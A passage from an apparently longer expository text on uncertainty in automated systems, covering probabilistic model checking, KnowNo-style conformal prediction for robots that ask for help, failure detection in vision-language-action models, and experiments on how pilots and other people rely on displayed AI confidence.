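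But the guarantee applies to the model, and the model may be wrong. Suppose a controller takes a robot past five places where a slip would end the run, and in the model, the chance of a slip is 4% at each. The probability of success is 0.96⁵ = 0.815, so the controller passes a requirement of 0.8. If the floor is slightly more slippery than the model assumes and the true chance is 5%, the probability of success is 0.774, which is below the requirement. PRISM would still compute 0.815, because it uses the model's 4%.

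Engineers can allow for this by giving the checker a range for each uncertain number and requiring the controller to pass throughout the range. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention models of this kind, and methods that calculate how sensitive a result is to an unknown value. Making the range narrow enough takes a lot of data. In the example, the controller passes only if the chance of a slip is below about 4.4%. If the robot slips in 4% of its recorded moves, engineers need roughly 11,000 moves for the usual 95% interval to lie entirely below that limit.

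Other errors are harder to express as a range. A map may leave out a door, or people may start using a corridor that the model treats as empty. *Understanding Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems* (Calinescu, Mirandola and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 51 researchers in the field. Nearly all said that the numbers in a model (96%) and its structure (94%) can be uncertain, and 82% said that the modelling language might be unable to capture something relevant. For uncertain structure, the participants recommended using several models and either averaging them or selecting among them.

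Checking also has to be computationally feasible. For a Pac-Man game of 100 moves, PRISM could not build the full model. It could still check the language model's controllers, because each controller rules out many moves, which left about 14 million states to examine. Statistical checking can handle larger systems, but it needs a good simulator and gives only an interval.

Model checking does not always remove the need for calibrated confidence. A robot may rely on a learned component to recognise obstacles, and the model being checked then has to include how often that component is wrong. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a framework that does this for mobile robots and for a system that monitors whether drivers are paying attention. If the component misses obstacles more often than the model specifies, the computed probability of a safe run will be too high, even if the calculation is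 correct.

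## KnowNo and robots that ask for help

A model checker can compute whether a robot is likely to meet a requirement, but someone has to write the requirement first. People usually instruct robots in ordinary language, which leaves things out. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, calculating the robot's movements won't reveal which bowl they mean, and the metal one could start a fire.

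*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes several possible next actions. Conformal prediction, which Shoush applied to business processes, then removes the implausible ones. If one action is left, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks a person.

### How KnowNo lists and scores the options

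KnowNo turns each decision into a multiple-choice question:

1. The language model receives a description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four different actions that the robot could take next.
2. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
3. The model has to name the correct option with a single letter, and KnowNo records the probability it gives to each letter.
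4. KnowNo keeps the options whose probability reaches a threshold. If more than one is left, the person chooses among them, or stops the robot if none is right.

The letters matter because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. In a simulated test with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", scoring whole sentences left an average of 4.06 options and the robot asked every time. Scoring letters left an average of 2.17 options, and the robot asked 79% of the time.

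### Conformal prediction step by step

The threshold comes from calibration examples, which are tasks like those the robot will face, with the right option marked by a person. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely. If there are *N* examples and the user accepts an error rate of *ε*, KnowNo sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

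⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is *q*, the prediction set for a new task contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

With 19 examples and an error allowance of 15%, KnowNo uses the 17th smallest score, because 20 × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.82, KnowNo keeps options with a probability of at least 0.18. For a new task with options at 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, it keeps the first two, so the robot asks for help. If the probabilities were 0.75, 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03, it would keep only the first, and the robot would act.

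If the new task comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 17 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 17th smallest calibration score, and whenever that happens the right option is in the set. So coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains an acceptable answer, is at least 85% on average. The argument requires the examples and the new task to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but the model's probabilities need not be accurate.

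The 85% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With only 19 examples, about 11% of sets would give a coverage below 75%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter calibration, with a nominal coverage of about 89%, so that 99% of possible calibration sets would reach the 85% target. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for plans with several steps.

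### Plans with several steps

If coverage is 85% at each of three steps and the errors are independent, the prediction set contains the right action at all three steps in only 61% of plans. The steps are also not exchangeable, because the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole plan as one calibration example and score it as 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to any of the right actions. If those probabilities were 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, the plan's score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The rest of the calibration is the same, and the robot applies the resulting threshold at every step. All the right actions are in their sets exactly when the least likely one is, so the guarantee holds for the whole plan. The robot can stray from the right actions only after a set has missed one, and that plan already counts as a failure under the guarantee.

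Longer plans usually contain a less certain step, which lowers the threshold. More options then survive at every step, and the robot asks more often. (Calibration over the much longer runs of software agents comes up again in the section on language-model agents.)

Some instructions have several acceptable answers, as when someone asks for a cola and both Coke and Pepsi are available. In these cases, KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option that the model rates highest, and the guarantee is that the set contains at least one acceptable option.

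### Success rates and requests for help

The first tests used a simulated robot arm with three blocks and three bowls. The instructions were vague about objects ("receptacle" for a bowl), numbers ("a few blocks") or positions ("next to the green bowl"). KnowNo's success rate stayed closer to the 85% target than any alternative's. It asked for help in 18% of the tasks with vague objects, 69% of those with vague positions and 79% of those with vague numbers.

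The main alternative, Simple Set, uses the same probabilities but treats them as accurate, adding options from the most likely down until their total probability exceeds the target. At the same success rate, KnowNo made up to 24% fewer requests for help than Simple Set. Another alternative, in which the model wrote out the set of plausible options itself, completed only 35% of the tasks with vague positions.

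Two tests used physical robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's partly stated preferences. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored or threw away objects. The researchers tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation, so the comparison is mainly about how much help each method asked for.

| Test | Method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Decisions with help |
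|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | Matched | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | No help | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | Matched | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No help | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans and asked for help less than Simple Set, but in the sorting test the robot still needed help at least once in 92% of trials. These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less.

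The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of action but not its execution. The robot had the right plan 87% of the time and its movements succeeded about 86% of the time, which together give a completion rate of 75%, close to the observed rate. To complete 85% of its tasks, such a robot would need the right plan 99% of the time.

### What an average of 85% allows

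The guarantee applies to all tasks together, including those on which the robot asks for help. In the kitchen test, 13% of plans were wrong and the robot acted alone on 33% of tasks. If all the wrong plans had been for tasks on which it acted alone, 39% of its unaided choices would have been wrong, and the guarantee would still have held. So when a set contains only one option, the guarantee does not mean that option has an 85% chance of being right.

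Success can also vary between kinds of task. Suppose 80% of instructions are clear, with 98% coverage, and the other 20% are vague, with 33% coverage. Average coverage is 85%, but the robot would fail most of the time for a person who habitually gives vague instructions. To protect that person, the designers would need to calibrate separately on vague instructions.

In one of the kitchen examples, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, and there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only the top drawer as an option because the language model was biased towards it. The person did mean the top drawer, so the robot succeeded, but it would have made the same choice for someone who meant the other one.

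The guarantee also assumes that the description of the scene is correct and that the person always answers correctly. If people answered 10% of the kitchen robot's requests wrongly, the share of correct plans could fall by up to seven percentage points. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that people answer correctly and proposes designing questions that are easy to answer.

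### How a weak model meets the target

Because the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality, a useless model can satisfy it. Suppose a model gives each of five options a probability of 0.2. Every calibration score is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.2 and all five options stay in the prediction set. Coverage is perfect, but the robot asks for help every time. This resembles the constant forecaster in the opening section, which was perfectly calibrated but gave every evening the same probability. Coverage therefore has to be judged together with how often the robot asks for help.

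When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, the weaker model tended to favour the letters D and E whatever the options were. It still produced correct plans 87% of the time, but it needed help on 86% of tasks instead of 67%. (They ran this comparison without the physical robot.)

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) give a more extreme example in *CoFineLLM*. They used a small language model, Gemma3-1B, to steer an agent around a grid with six possible actions, such as turning left or picking up an object. To reach a 95% target, the untrained model kept all six actions in every set, so the agent asked for help at every step.

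Their remedy is to train the model to produce smaller sets. The training program repeatedly recalculates the conformal threshold. It adds a penalty when the set contains both the right action and a wrong one, but not when the right action is missing, so that the model first learns to include the right action and then to exclude wrong ones. Most of the drop in requests came from ordinary training on the same examples, which taught the model the task and reduced requests to 12.7% of steps. The extra penalty reduced them to 9.7% with the same coverage of 98.7%, and the share of missions without any request rose from 41% to 50%.

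*Introspective Planning* (2024) tries to improve the scores without changing the model, by having it reason about the ambiguity before it rates the options. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), an uncertain robot first seeks help from its teammates. The robots choose their actions again in a different order, and one of them asks a person only if several options still remain.

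### Asking for a demonstration

Asking a question helps when the robot doesn't know what the person wants, but not when it understands the request and lacks the skill. For example, the robot may only be able to insert a block into the right-hand hole when the person wants it in the left. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates these two cases, which KnowNo cannot do because it assumes that the robot can execute any plan.

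Their system samples ten movements from the robot's control policy, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. A model that handles both images and text describes these results in words and rates them against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". Conformal prediction then produces a set, as in KnowNo, and the robot responds in one of three ways:

- If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
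- If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to guide the arm, and it learns from the correction.

The researchers changed the score so that the set should contain every acceptable option instead of at least one. This makes the robot less likely to guess an unstated preference, as KnowNo did with the drawer. They also have the model list what the person might mean before it rates the options. Without this step, if all ten samples put the block in the right-hand hole, the model tends to accept that hole and overlook that the person may be left-handed.

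In tests with a physical arm, asking for clarification raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version that trusted the model's first choice. Learning from the corrections added another 15 points. When the robot placed a cup, people intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when they watched and chose when to step in, and 16% when disagreement among several control policies triggered the request. These rates count a spoken answer as one step. The evidence is limited, because each test had only 40 trials, and the guarantee assumes that the simulator and the descriptions are accurate.

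### Robots that turn images into movements

Many newer robots do not choose from a list of actions. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces the movements directly, as a long sequence of small numerical codes. Errors tend to build up gradually, for example when the gripper drifts away from a cup, so there may be no single wrong choice for the robot to ask about.

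In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tested when such a robot in a toy kitchen should ask for help. They marked whether the robot needed help at each step of 160 runs, then compared a conformal threshold on the model's overall uncertainty with a small neural network that learned from the pattern of uncertainty across the codes.

| Method | Needed requests that it made | Requests that were needed | Accuracy |
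|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | 82% | 32% | 48% |
| Learned network | 78% | 80% | 89% |

The conformal threshold missed at most 20% of the steps that needed help, as the researchers had intended. But two thirds of its requests were unnecessary, so the weakness was in the uncertainty score. Applying a conformal threshold to the learned network's output might keep the guarantee while reducing unnecessary requests.

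Another approach is to watch for signs that the whole task is about to fail. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the robot model's internal signals and sets the alarm threshold from successful runs. This limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, but a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet this guarantee. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead guarantees that the warning system will flag a chosen share of the errors.

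*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on both false alarms and failures that the detector misses or detects too late. On familiar kinds of task, both limits held in every test where the method could find a suitable threshold, compared with 57–71% of tests for earlier detectors. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40–86% of tests, compared with at most 21% for earlier detectors.

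Even when both limits hold, many alarms may be false. If 10% of runs fail, and a detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successes, 100 runs produce eight correct alarms and nine false ones. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also calculate the probability of failure after an alarm.

### Calibrating on whole tasks

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) present R2-VLA in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The system predicts how far each of a robot's movements will be from what an expert would do, and asks for help when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. They choose this threshold by counting failed tasks, because an operator probably cares more about whether the robot finishes the job than about any single movement.

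Asking for help at one step changes everything that follows, so recordings made with one threshold can't show the effect of another. R2-VLA therefore reruns the calibration tasks with each candidate threshold. It accepts a threshold only if the tasks produce so few failures that the result would be very unlikely at the highest failure rate the user allows. It then picks the accepted threshold with the fewest requests for help.

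Suppose the user allows 20% of tasks to fail, and the system tests 20 thresholds on 200 calibration tasks. To keep the total chance of accepting a bad threshold below 10%, each test can have at most a 0.5% chance of accepting one (10% divided by 20). A threshold then passes only if at most 25 of the 200 tasks fail, or 12.5%. This cutoff is stricter than 20% because a limited number of tasks gives only an estimate of the true failure rate, and testing more thresholds makes it stricter still.

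In simulation, R2-VLA reached the target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of robot model and task type, and missed the other by about one percentage point. However, some targets were as low as 35%, and it asked for help at 14–66% of steps. With one robot model, average success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% with help at about half the steps. Asking for help the same number of times at random moments gave 65.5%, so the choice of when to ask mattered. The help came from a separately trained control policy, and a human expert might do better or worse.

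R2-VLA stores the expert's corrections as examples for later tasks. This changes the robot's behaviour, so the old threshold may no longer be valid, and the system has to calibrate again on fresh tasks after each update. With repeated updates, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less often.

### Changed conditions

The guarantee does not hold when new tasks differ from the calibration tasks, but coverage does not always fall. In Wang and colleagues' test, the trained model still had 98.1% coverage when it moved from grids with keys and boxes to grids with traffic cones and cars. However, the new grids were also smaller, which may have made the tasks easier.

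Calibration can become unreliable even when a robot's tasks stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined eight small language models after changes to their numerical precision, which engineers often reduce to save memory, and their temperature, which controls how random their answers are. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and operation substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under other settings. A robot's developers should therefore recalibrate after changing either setting.

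If engineers can say how large a shift might be, they can build in a margin for it. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) uses a learned model to generate plausible new environments, then applies a robust form of conformal prediction that allows for some difference between the generated environments and the real one. In simulation, the robots stayed safe under several kinds of shift. The protection depends on the real difference staying within the allowance.

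Online conformal prediction adjusts the threshold during operation instead. In a common version, the score limit *q* changes after each task by

*γ*(*miss* − *ε*),

where *miss* is 1 if the set lacked the right option and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is a small step size. With *γ* = 0.02 and *ε* = 0.15, each miss raises *q* by 0.017, which makes later sets larger, and each success lowers it by 0.003. The two balance when 15% of the sets miss. This controls the error rate over a long period even if conditions change, but it permits a run of errors just after a change. It also needs to know the right answer after every task, which a robot rarely does when it acts alone. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the method to cases where an expert gives feedback only some of the time.

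### Mistakes with different costs

KnowNo counts every wrong action as one error, whether the robot brings the wrong crisps or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Conformal risk control replaces the error count with a measure of harm. *CORA* (2026) applies it to software agents that operate mobile phones and limits the rate of harmful actions they carry out. In the simplest version, with 99 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the system picks the least cautious threshold that allows at most four harmful actions in those cases. This meets the limit because (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5%, where the 1 added to the four allows for the new case being harmful.

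A limit on harm does not account for the burden of asking for help. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) chooses the uncertainty threshold that minimises the total penalty for errors and requests on test data. When the penalty for an error was only slightly higher than for a request, the robot did best to accept every prediction. When it was 20 times as high, the robot did best to act only if its uncertainty was below 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation assumes that each request has a fixed penalty and that nothing goes wrong afterwards.

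*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also accounts for the person's mistakes, and calibrates each type of outcome separately so that rare ones get their own coverage. Suppose a wrong action costs 20 euros, a request costs 1 euro, and the person answers wrongly 5% of the time. A request then costs 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 euros on average, so the robot should ask when its own chance of error is above 10%. If the person were wrong 20% of the time, that threshold would rise to 25%.

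## Pilots using an icing adviser that displays its confidence

The calculations for KnowNo's requests assume that people make errors at a fixed rate, but how well people decide also depends on what the system shows them. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with pilots in a flight simulator. A neural network advised the pilots about ice forming on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the adviser was overall, while the other saw its confidence change during the flight. The adaptation is a change in how the pilot flies, and the fallback is the pilot's own judgement.

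### Why wrong advice about ice is dangerous

Ice on the wings or the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the tail) disturbs the airflow and can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. If a wing stalls, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. A tailplane stall requires the opposite response, as Wood (2009) points out in *NASA video reveals icing’s affect on tailplanes*, so a pilot who confuses the two stalls makes the problem worse.

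Pilots often have little evidence about icing. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on looking for ice. However, pilots may not always be able to see some surfaces, such as the tailplane. The researchers therefore designed a system that works out the effect of the ice from how the aircraft responds.

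The first experiment tested advice without a confidence display. Twenty-seven commercial pilots, randomly split into three groups, each flew 20 simulated landing approaches: eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with no ice. One group had no adviser, the second had a status display showing where the ice was, and the third had a command display recommending a response. The information was correct 70% of the time. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an adviser, 18% with correct information and 89% with wrong information.

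If those rates held on all icy approaches, pilots would stall on 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39% of approaches with the adviser, compared with 30% without it. The adviser would need to be right about 83% of the time to bring the stall rate down to 30%.

A separate confidence for each piece of advice could change this. Suppose half the advice has a calibrated confidence of 90% and the other half 50%, so the average is still 70%. If the cockpit showed only the stronger half, pilots would stall on about 25% of those approaches and 30% of the rest, or just under 28% overall, which is slightly better than having no adviser. Azure's scheduler uses this kind of threshold, but McGuirl and Sarter left the decision to the pilots.

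### What changed when pilots saw the confidence

Thirty instructor pilots, 15 in each group, each flew 28 approaches in a motion-based simulator. The group with the confidence display saw a graph of the adviser's current and recent confidence, which could be high, low or variable.

McGuirl and Sarter report that the pilots who saw the adviser's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. These pilots were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work, and they estimated the adviser's accuracy more precisely.

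The reversals matter because the two kinds of stall need opposite responses. A pilot who follows wrong advice can still recover by noticing that the aircraft is not responding and switching to the opposite response in time. The confidence display may therefore have helped pilots both choose a response and judge whether it was working.

But some pilots used the display too crudely. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in a later review of the experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, that a common strategy was to disagree with all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. Low confidence is a reason to check a recommendation, but doing the opposite makes sense only if the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right.

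### What the experiment cannot separate

The display showed one group of pilots the adviser's current confidence and how it had changed over time, and was a constant reminder that the adviser could be wrong. The experiment does not show which of these prevented the stalls. A third group with a display of random values would have helped to answer this, as would a group with regular warnings to check the aircraft's response.

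Both groups had an adviser, so the comparison shows that an adviser with a confidence display was better than one without, but not that it was better than no adviser. This matters because wrong advice nearly tripled the share of stalls in the earlier experiment.

The design also cannot show why pilots reversed their responses. They may have done so because the adviser's confidence fell, or because the display had made them trust the adviser less from the start. The display would need to be accurate from moment to moment in the first case, but a good briefing before the flight might be just as effective in the second.

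Each group flew 420 approaches, but approaches by the same pilot tend to resemble each other because some pilots are more skilled or more trusting than others. If any two approaches by the same pilot had a correlation of 0.1, the 420 approaches would provide about as much information as 420/(1 + 27 × 0.1) ≈ 114 independent ones.

### Appropriate reliance

Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance, or misuse, and rejecting correct advice underreliance, or disuse. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nobody can do this perfectly, so studies measure both kinds of error. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) does this for cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. It counts how often people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right, and how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong.

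A display can lead people to accept more advice but make fewer correct decisions. Suppose an adviser chooses between two actions and is right in 70 of 100 cases. A person accepts 60 of the 70 correct recommendations and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. That gives 80 correct decisions, 60 from accepting correct advice and 20 from rejecting wrong advice. After a redesign, the person accepts 68 of the correct recommendations and 20 of the wrong ones. Acceptance has risen from 70 to 88, but correct decisions have fallen to 78. If wrong advice does as much damage as it did in the icing simulator, the loss is greater still. Higher reported trust is even weaker evidence of improvement than higher acceptance, because it doesn't show what people did.

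Counting errors after the event can also be unfair to the person. Someone who accepts advice with a calibrated confidence of 90% will be wrong one time in ten, and each of those errors counts as overreliance, even though accepting the advice may have been the best choice given what the person knew and the time available.

### Confidence labels with no effect on accuracy

Tatasciore and colleagues ran a larger test, in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For 67 students, each recommendation was labelled "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". They learned in training that these labels meant a 60% and a 90% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate. All the students had 25 seconds for each decision and found out afterwards whether they and the adviser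 had been right.

| | No label | With labels | "Somewhat confident" only | "Highly confident" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Correct decisions (calculated) | 84% | 85% | 82% | 88% |

The labels made no significant difference to accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. The students did notice them, and when the label was "highly confident" they accepted more advice and decided in 10.3 seconds instead of 12.0. But they accepted more of both the correct and the wrong advice, so they became no better at telling the two apart.

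The labels may have had little room to improve the students' accuracy. A student who accepted all the "highly confident" advice without checking it would have been right on 90% of those missions, compared with the 88% that students achieved. With no change on the other missions, overall accuracy would have risen by only about one percentage point. The students could also check the recommendation against data on the screen, and they had made 82–84% of decisions correctly in practice without an adviser. A pilot in icing conditions has less information to check advice against and less time to check it, which may be why displaying confidence helped the pilots but not the students.

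A student who followed the pilots' strategy and rejected every "somewhat confident" recommendation would have been right on only 40% of those missions.

Showing how the adviser had reached its recommendation worked better. In half of the missions, students saw which vehicle the adviser rated higher on each criterion and how it had calculated the scores. This raised the share of correct decisions by about four percentage points, and students decided faster and with a lower workload. Nearly all of the gain came from students accepting correct advice more often. They rejected wrong advice about as often as without the explanation.

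Results from other studies of graded confidence are also mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues review experiments in which alarms with several levels of likelihood led to better decisions than on-off alarms. But when people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, showing confidence as a percentage or a likelihood ratio did not improve their use of the advice.

### When people use calibrated confidence badly

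Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, briefly showed 41 students radar images and gave them a detection aid that displayed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that an image contained a target. These confidence levels matched how often a target was present. With clear images, students falsely reported a target in 36% of the empty images when they had no aid, 63% when the aid showed 75%, and 26% when it showed 25%.

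Some of that increase is rational, because when targets are common it makes sense to answer "target" in doubtful cases, even though this produces more false alarms among the empty images. But the figures imply that students were right about 70% of the time when the aid showed 75%, and always answering "target" would have been right 75% of the time. When the aid showed 25%, the students would also have done better by always answering "no target". They combined the aid's useful information poorly with what they had seen.

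They also paid attention to the aid's reputation. Some students read that it was an advanced expert system and others that it was obsolete, although both versions gave the same advice. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 50%, students raised false alarms on 68% of the empty images with the "expert" aid and 58% with the "obsolete" one. An operator's response to a confidence percentage may therefore depend partly on how the supplier describes the product.

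People can also overlook a change in reliability. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants used a drone to look for potholes, either manually or with automatic inspection. In bad weather, an indicator showed a large drop in the automation's reliability, but participants who received no further prompt kept using the automatic inspection. Prompts that appeared only when participants seemed to trust the automation too much improved their ability to tell potholes from intact road, and the improvement was significant for verbal prompts. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

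This could be a problem for the icing display, which always shows the confidence. Pilots watching many other instruments may not notice when the confidence falls.

### Recent experiments with AI advice

In ten experiments, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) varied the help people received in judging whether AI-written sentences were true. Showing the AI's verdict and its confidence caused overreliance, and people did better with search results and selected evidence alone. This resembles the first icing experiment, in which pilots made fewer errors with the status display than with the command display when the information was wrong. Bragg and colleagues still thought a command might be preferable when a pilot has to act at once.

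In the fact-checking study, software also combined the human and AI ratings according to confidence, and the result was more accurate than either kind of rating alone. So a confidence score can help to divide the work even when showing it to people makes their own judgements worse.

People who are told only an AI's overall accuracy can rely too little on its advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants (about 27, judging by the test statistics) answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally an explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw its answers. The explanations made them more confident, but their accuracy slipped to 48.8%. They would probably have done better by accepting more of the AI's answers, since always accepting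 them would have given an accuracy of about 76% if the AI was as accurate as before.

Displayed certainty can affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment with 208 participants, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people rated their confidence about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. The difference between correct and incorrect advice was only about 0.14 points, so people's confidence depended more on how certain the AI appeared than on whether it was right. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) calls this kind of influence "confidence alignment" and warns that it could make people worse at judging when to rely on themselves. An operator meant to catch the AI's errors would then have the least doubt about errors the AI made with high certainty.

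Whether people accept an AI's advice depends on its content as well as its confidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly reject an AI's confident judgements when these are accusations.

### Prediction sets and reversed confidence

A system could show a set of plausible answers, as KnowNo does, instead of a percentage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains why it is hard to say how a person should use such a set. A calibrated probability can be used directly to calculate expected loss, but a prediction set does not show which of its members are more likely. If an icing adviser showed "wing or tailplane", a pilot could not tell whether the chances were 50% each or 85% and 15%. If those were the only two possible answers, the set would also rule nothing out. Sets are more useful when there are many possible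 answers and the person can easily choose among the few that remain.

People could in principle correct badly calibrated percentages in their heads. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an online experiment on whether they can learn to do so from experience. In one version, the AI was more likely to be right when its displayed confidence was low. An ideal observer who read the scale backwards could still tell correct answers from wrong ones 97% of the time, the same as with ordinary confidence scores. Participants had only about nine minutes to learn to do this.

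### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

People often know something that the adviser doesn't. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) proves that this can be a problem even when the adviser is perfectly calibrated and the person is rational.

In this example with invented numbers, an adviser reports 60% or 80% confidence that the ice is on the tailplane, not the wings. It has no sensor for the force of the air on the tail's control surfaces, but the pilot can sometimes feel the controls shake. At 60%, the ice is light and the shaking doesn't help the pilot work out where it is. At 80%, the ice is usually heavy enough to shake the controls, so if they are still, the adviser is probably relying on a faulty sensor. The table shows how often the ice is on the tailplane in 200 approaches.

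| Adviser's confidence | Controls shake | Controls are still | All approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 100 |
| 80% | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 of 100 |

The last column shows that the adviser is perfectly calibrated. But when the controls are still, tailplane ice is less likely at 80% confidence than at 60%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the pilot should follow the adviser except when the controls are still and the confidence is 80%. This gives 30 + 30 + 76 + 16 = 152 correct decisions, or 76%.

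To find this rule, the pilot would have to trust the adviser more when its confidence is lower, the reverse of what most people would assume. A monotone rule is one under which trust in a recommendation never falls when the adviser's confidence or the person's own confidence rises. The best monotone rule in the example is to assume tailplane ice only when the controls shake. It gives 142 correct decisions (71%), barely better than always following the adviser (70%).

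The confidence is human-aligned if this conflict does not arise. Roughly, let *h* be the person's own confidence before the advice and *b* the adviser's confidence. For any two cases with *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′, alignment requires that

P(claim is true | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(claim is true | *h*′, *b*′) + *α*,

where *α* is a small allowance. In the example, the probability drops from 60% to 20% when only the adviser's confidence rises, so *α* would have to be at least 0.4. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that when the confidence is aligned, some monotone rule is close to the best possible. When it is not aligned, a person who sticks to monotone rules can miss the best one, however carefully they choose.

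Their analysis of data from earlier human experiments suggests that people do follow monotone rules. Whatever their initial confidence, participants moved further towards a positive answer when the classifier's score was higher. The scores violated alignment in three of the tasks (art, sarcasm and census data), and the researchers found signs that decisions in those tasks were worse than they could have been.

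One remedy is multicalibration, which here means making the adviser's confidence accurate both on average and within each group of cases where the pilot has similar confidence. The pilot would tell the icing adviser whether the controls were shaking, and the adviser would replace its 80% with 95% or 20%. A pilot who then assumed tailplane ice whenever the number was above 50% would reach the full 76%. Engineers could instead add a sensor for the missing cue. Bragg and colleagues' neural network was most accurate when it could measure the force on the control surfaces, and it made larger errors without that measurement.

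Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people playing an online card game. The researchers could vary how well the AI's confidence aligned with the players' own. Players did better when alignment was higher, and correcting the AI's confidence by multicalibration improved both alignment and results. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) extends the theory to people who learn from repeated decisions and finds that alignment makes the best rule easier to learn.

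The card game is good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers controlled what the players and the AI each knew. In a cockpit, they would first have to find out what the pilot knows. Asking takes time, and a pilot startled by a stall may not give a reliable answer.

### Which results apply under time pressure

McGuirl and Sarter suggest that their findings could guide the design of decision aids for other fast-moving work. Their study is the most relevant evidence here because experienced pilots had to act quickly and could feel the aircraft's response. However, it is only one study of 30 people in a simulator, where a stall has no real consequences.

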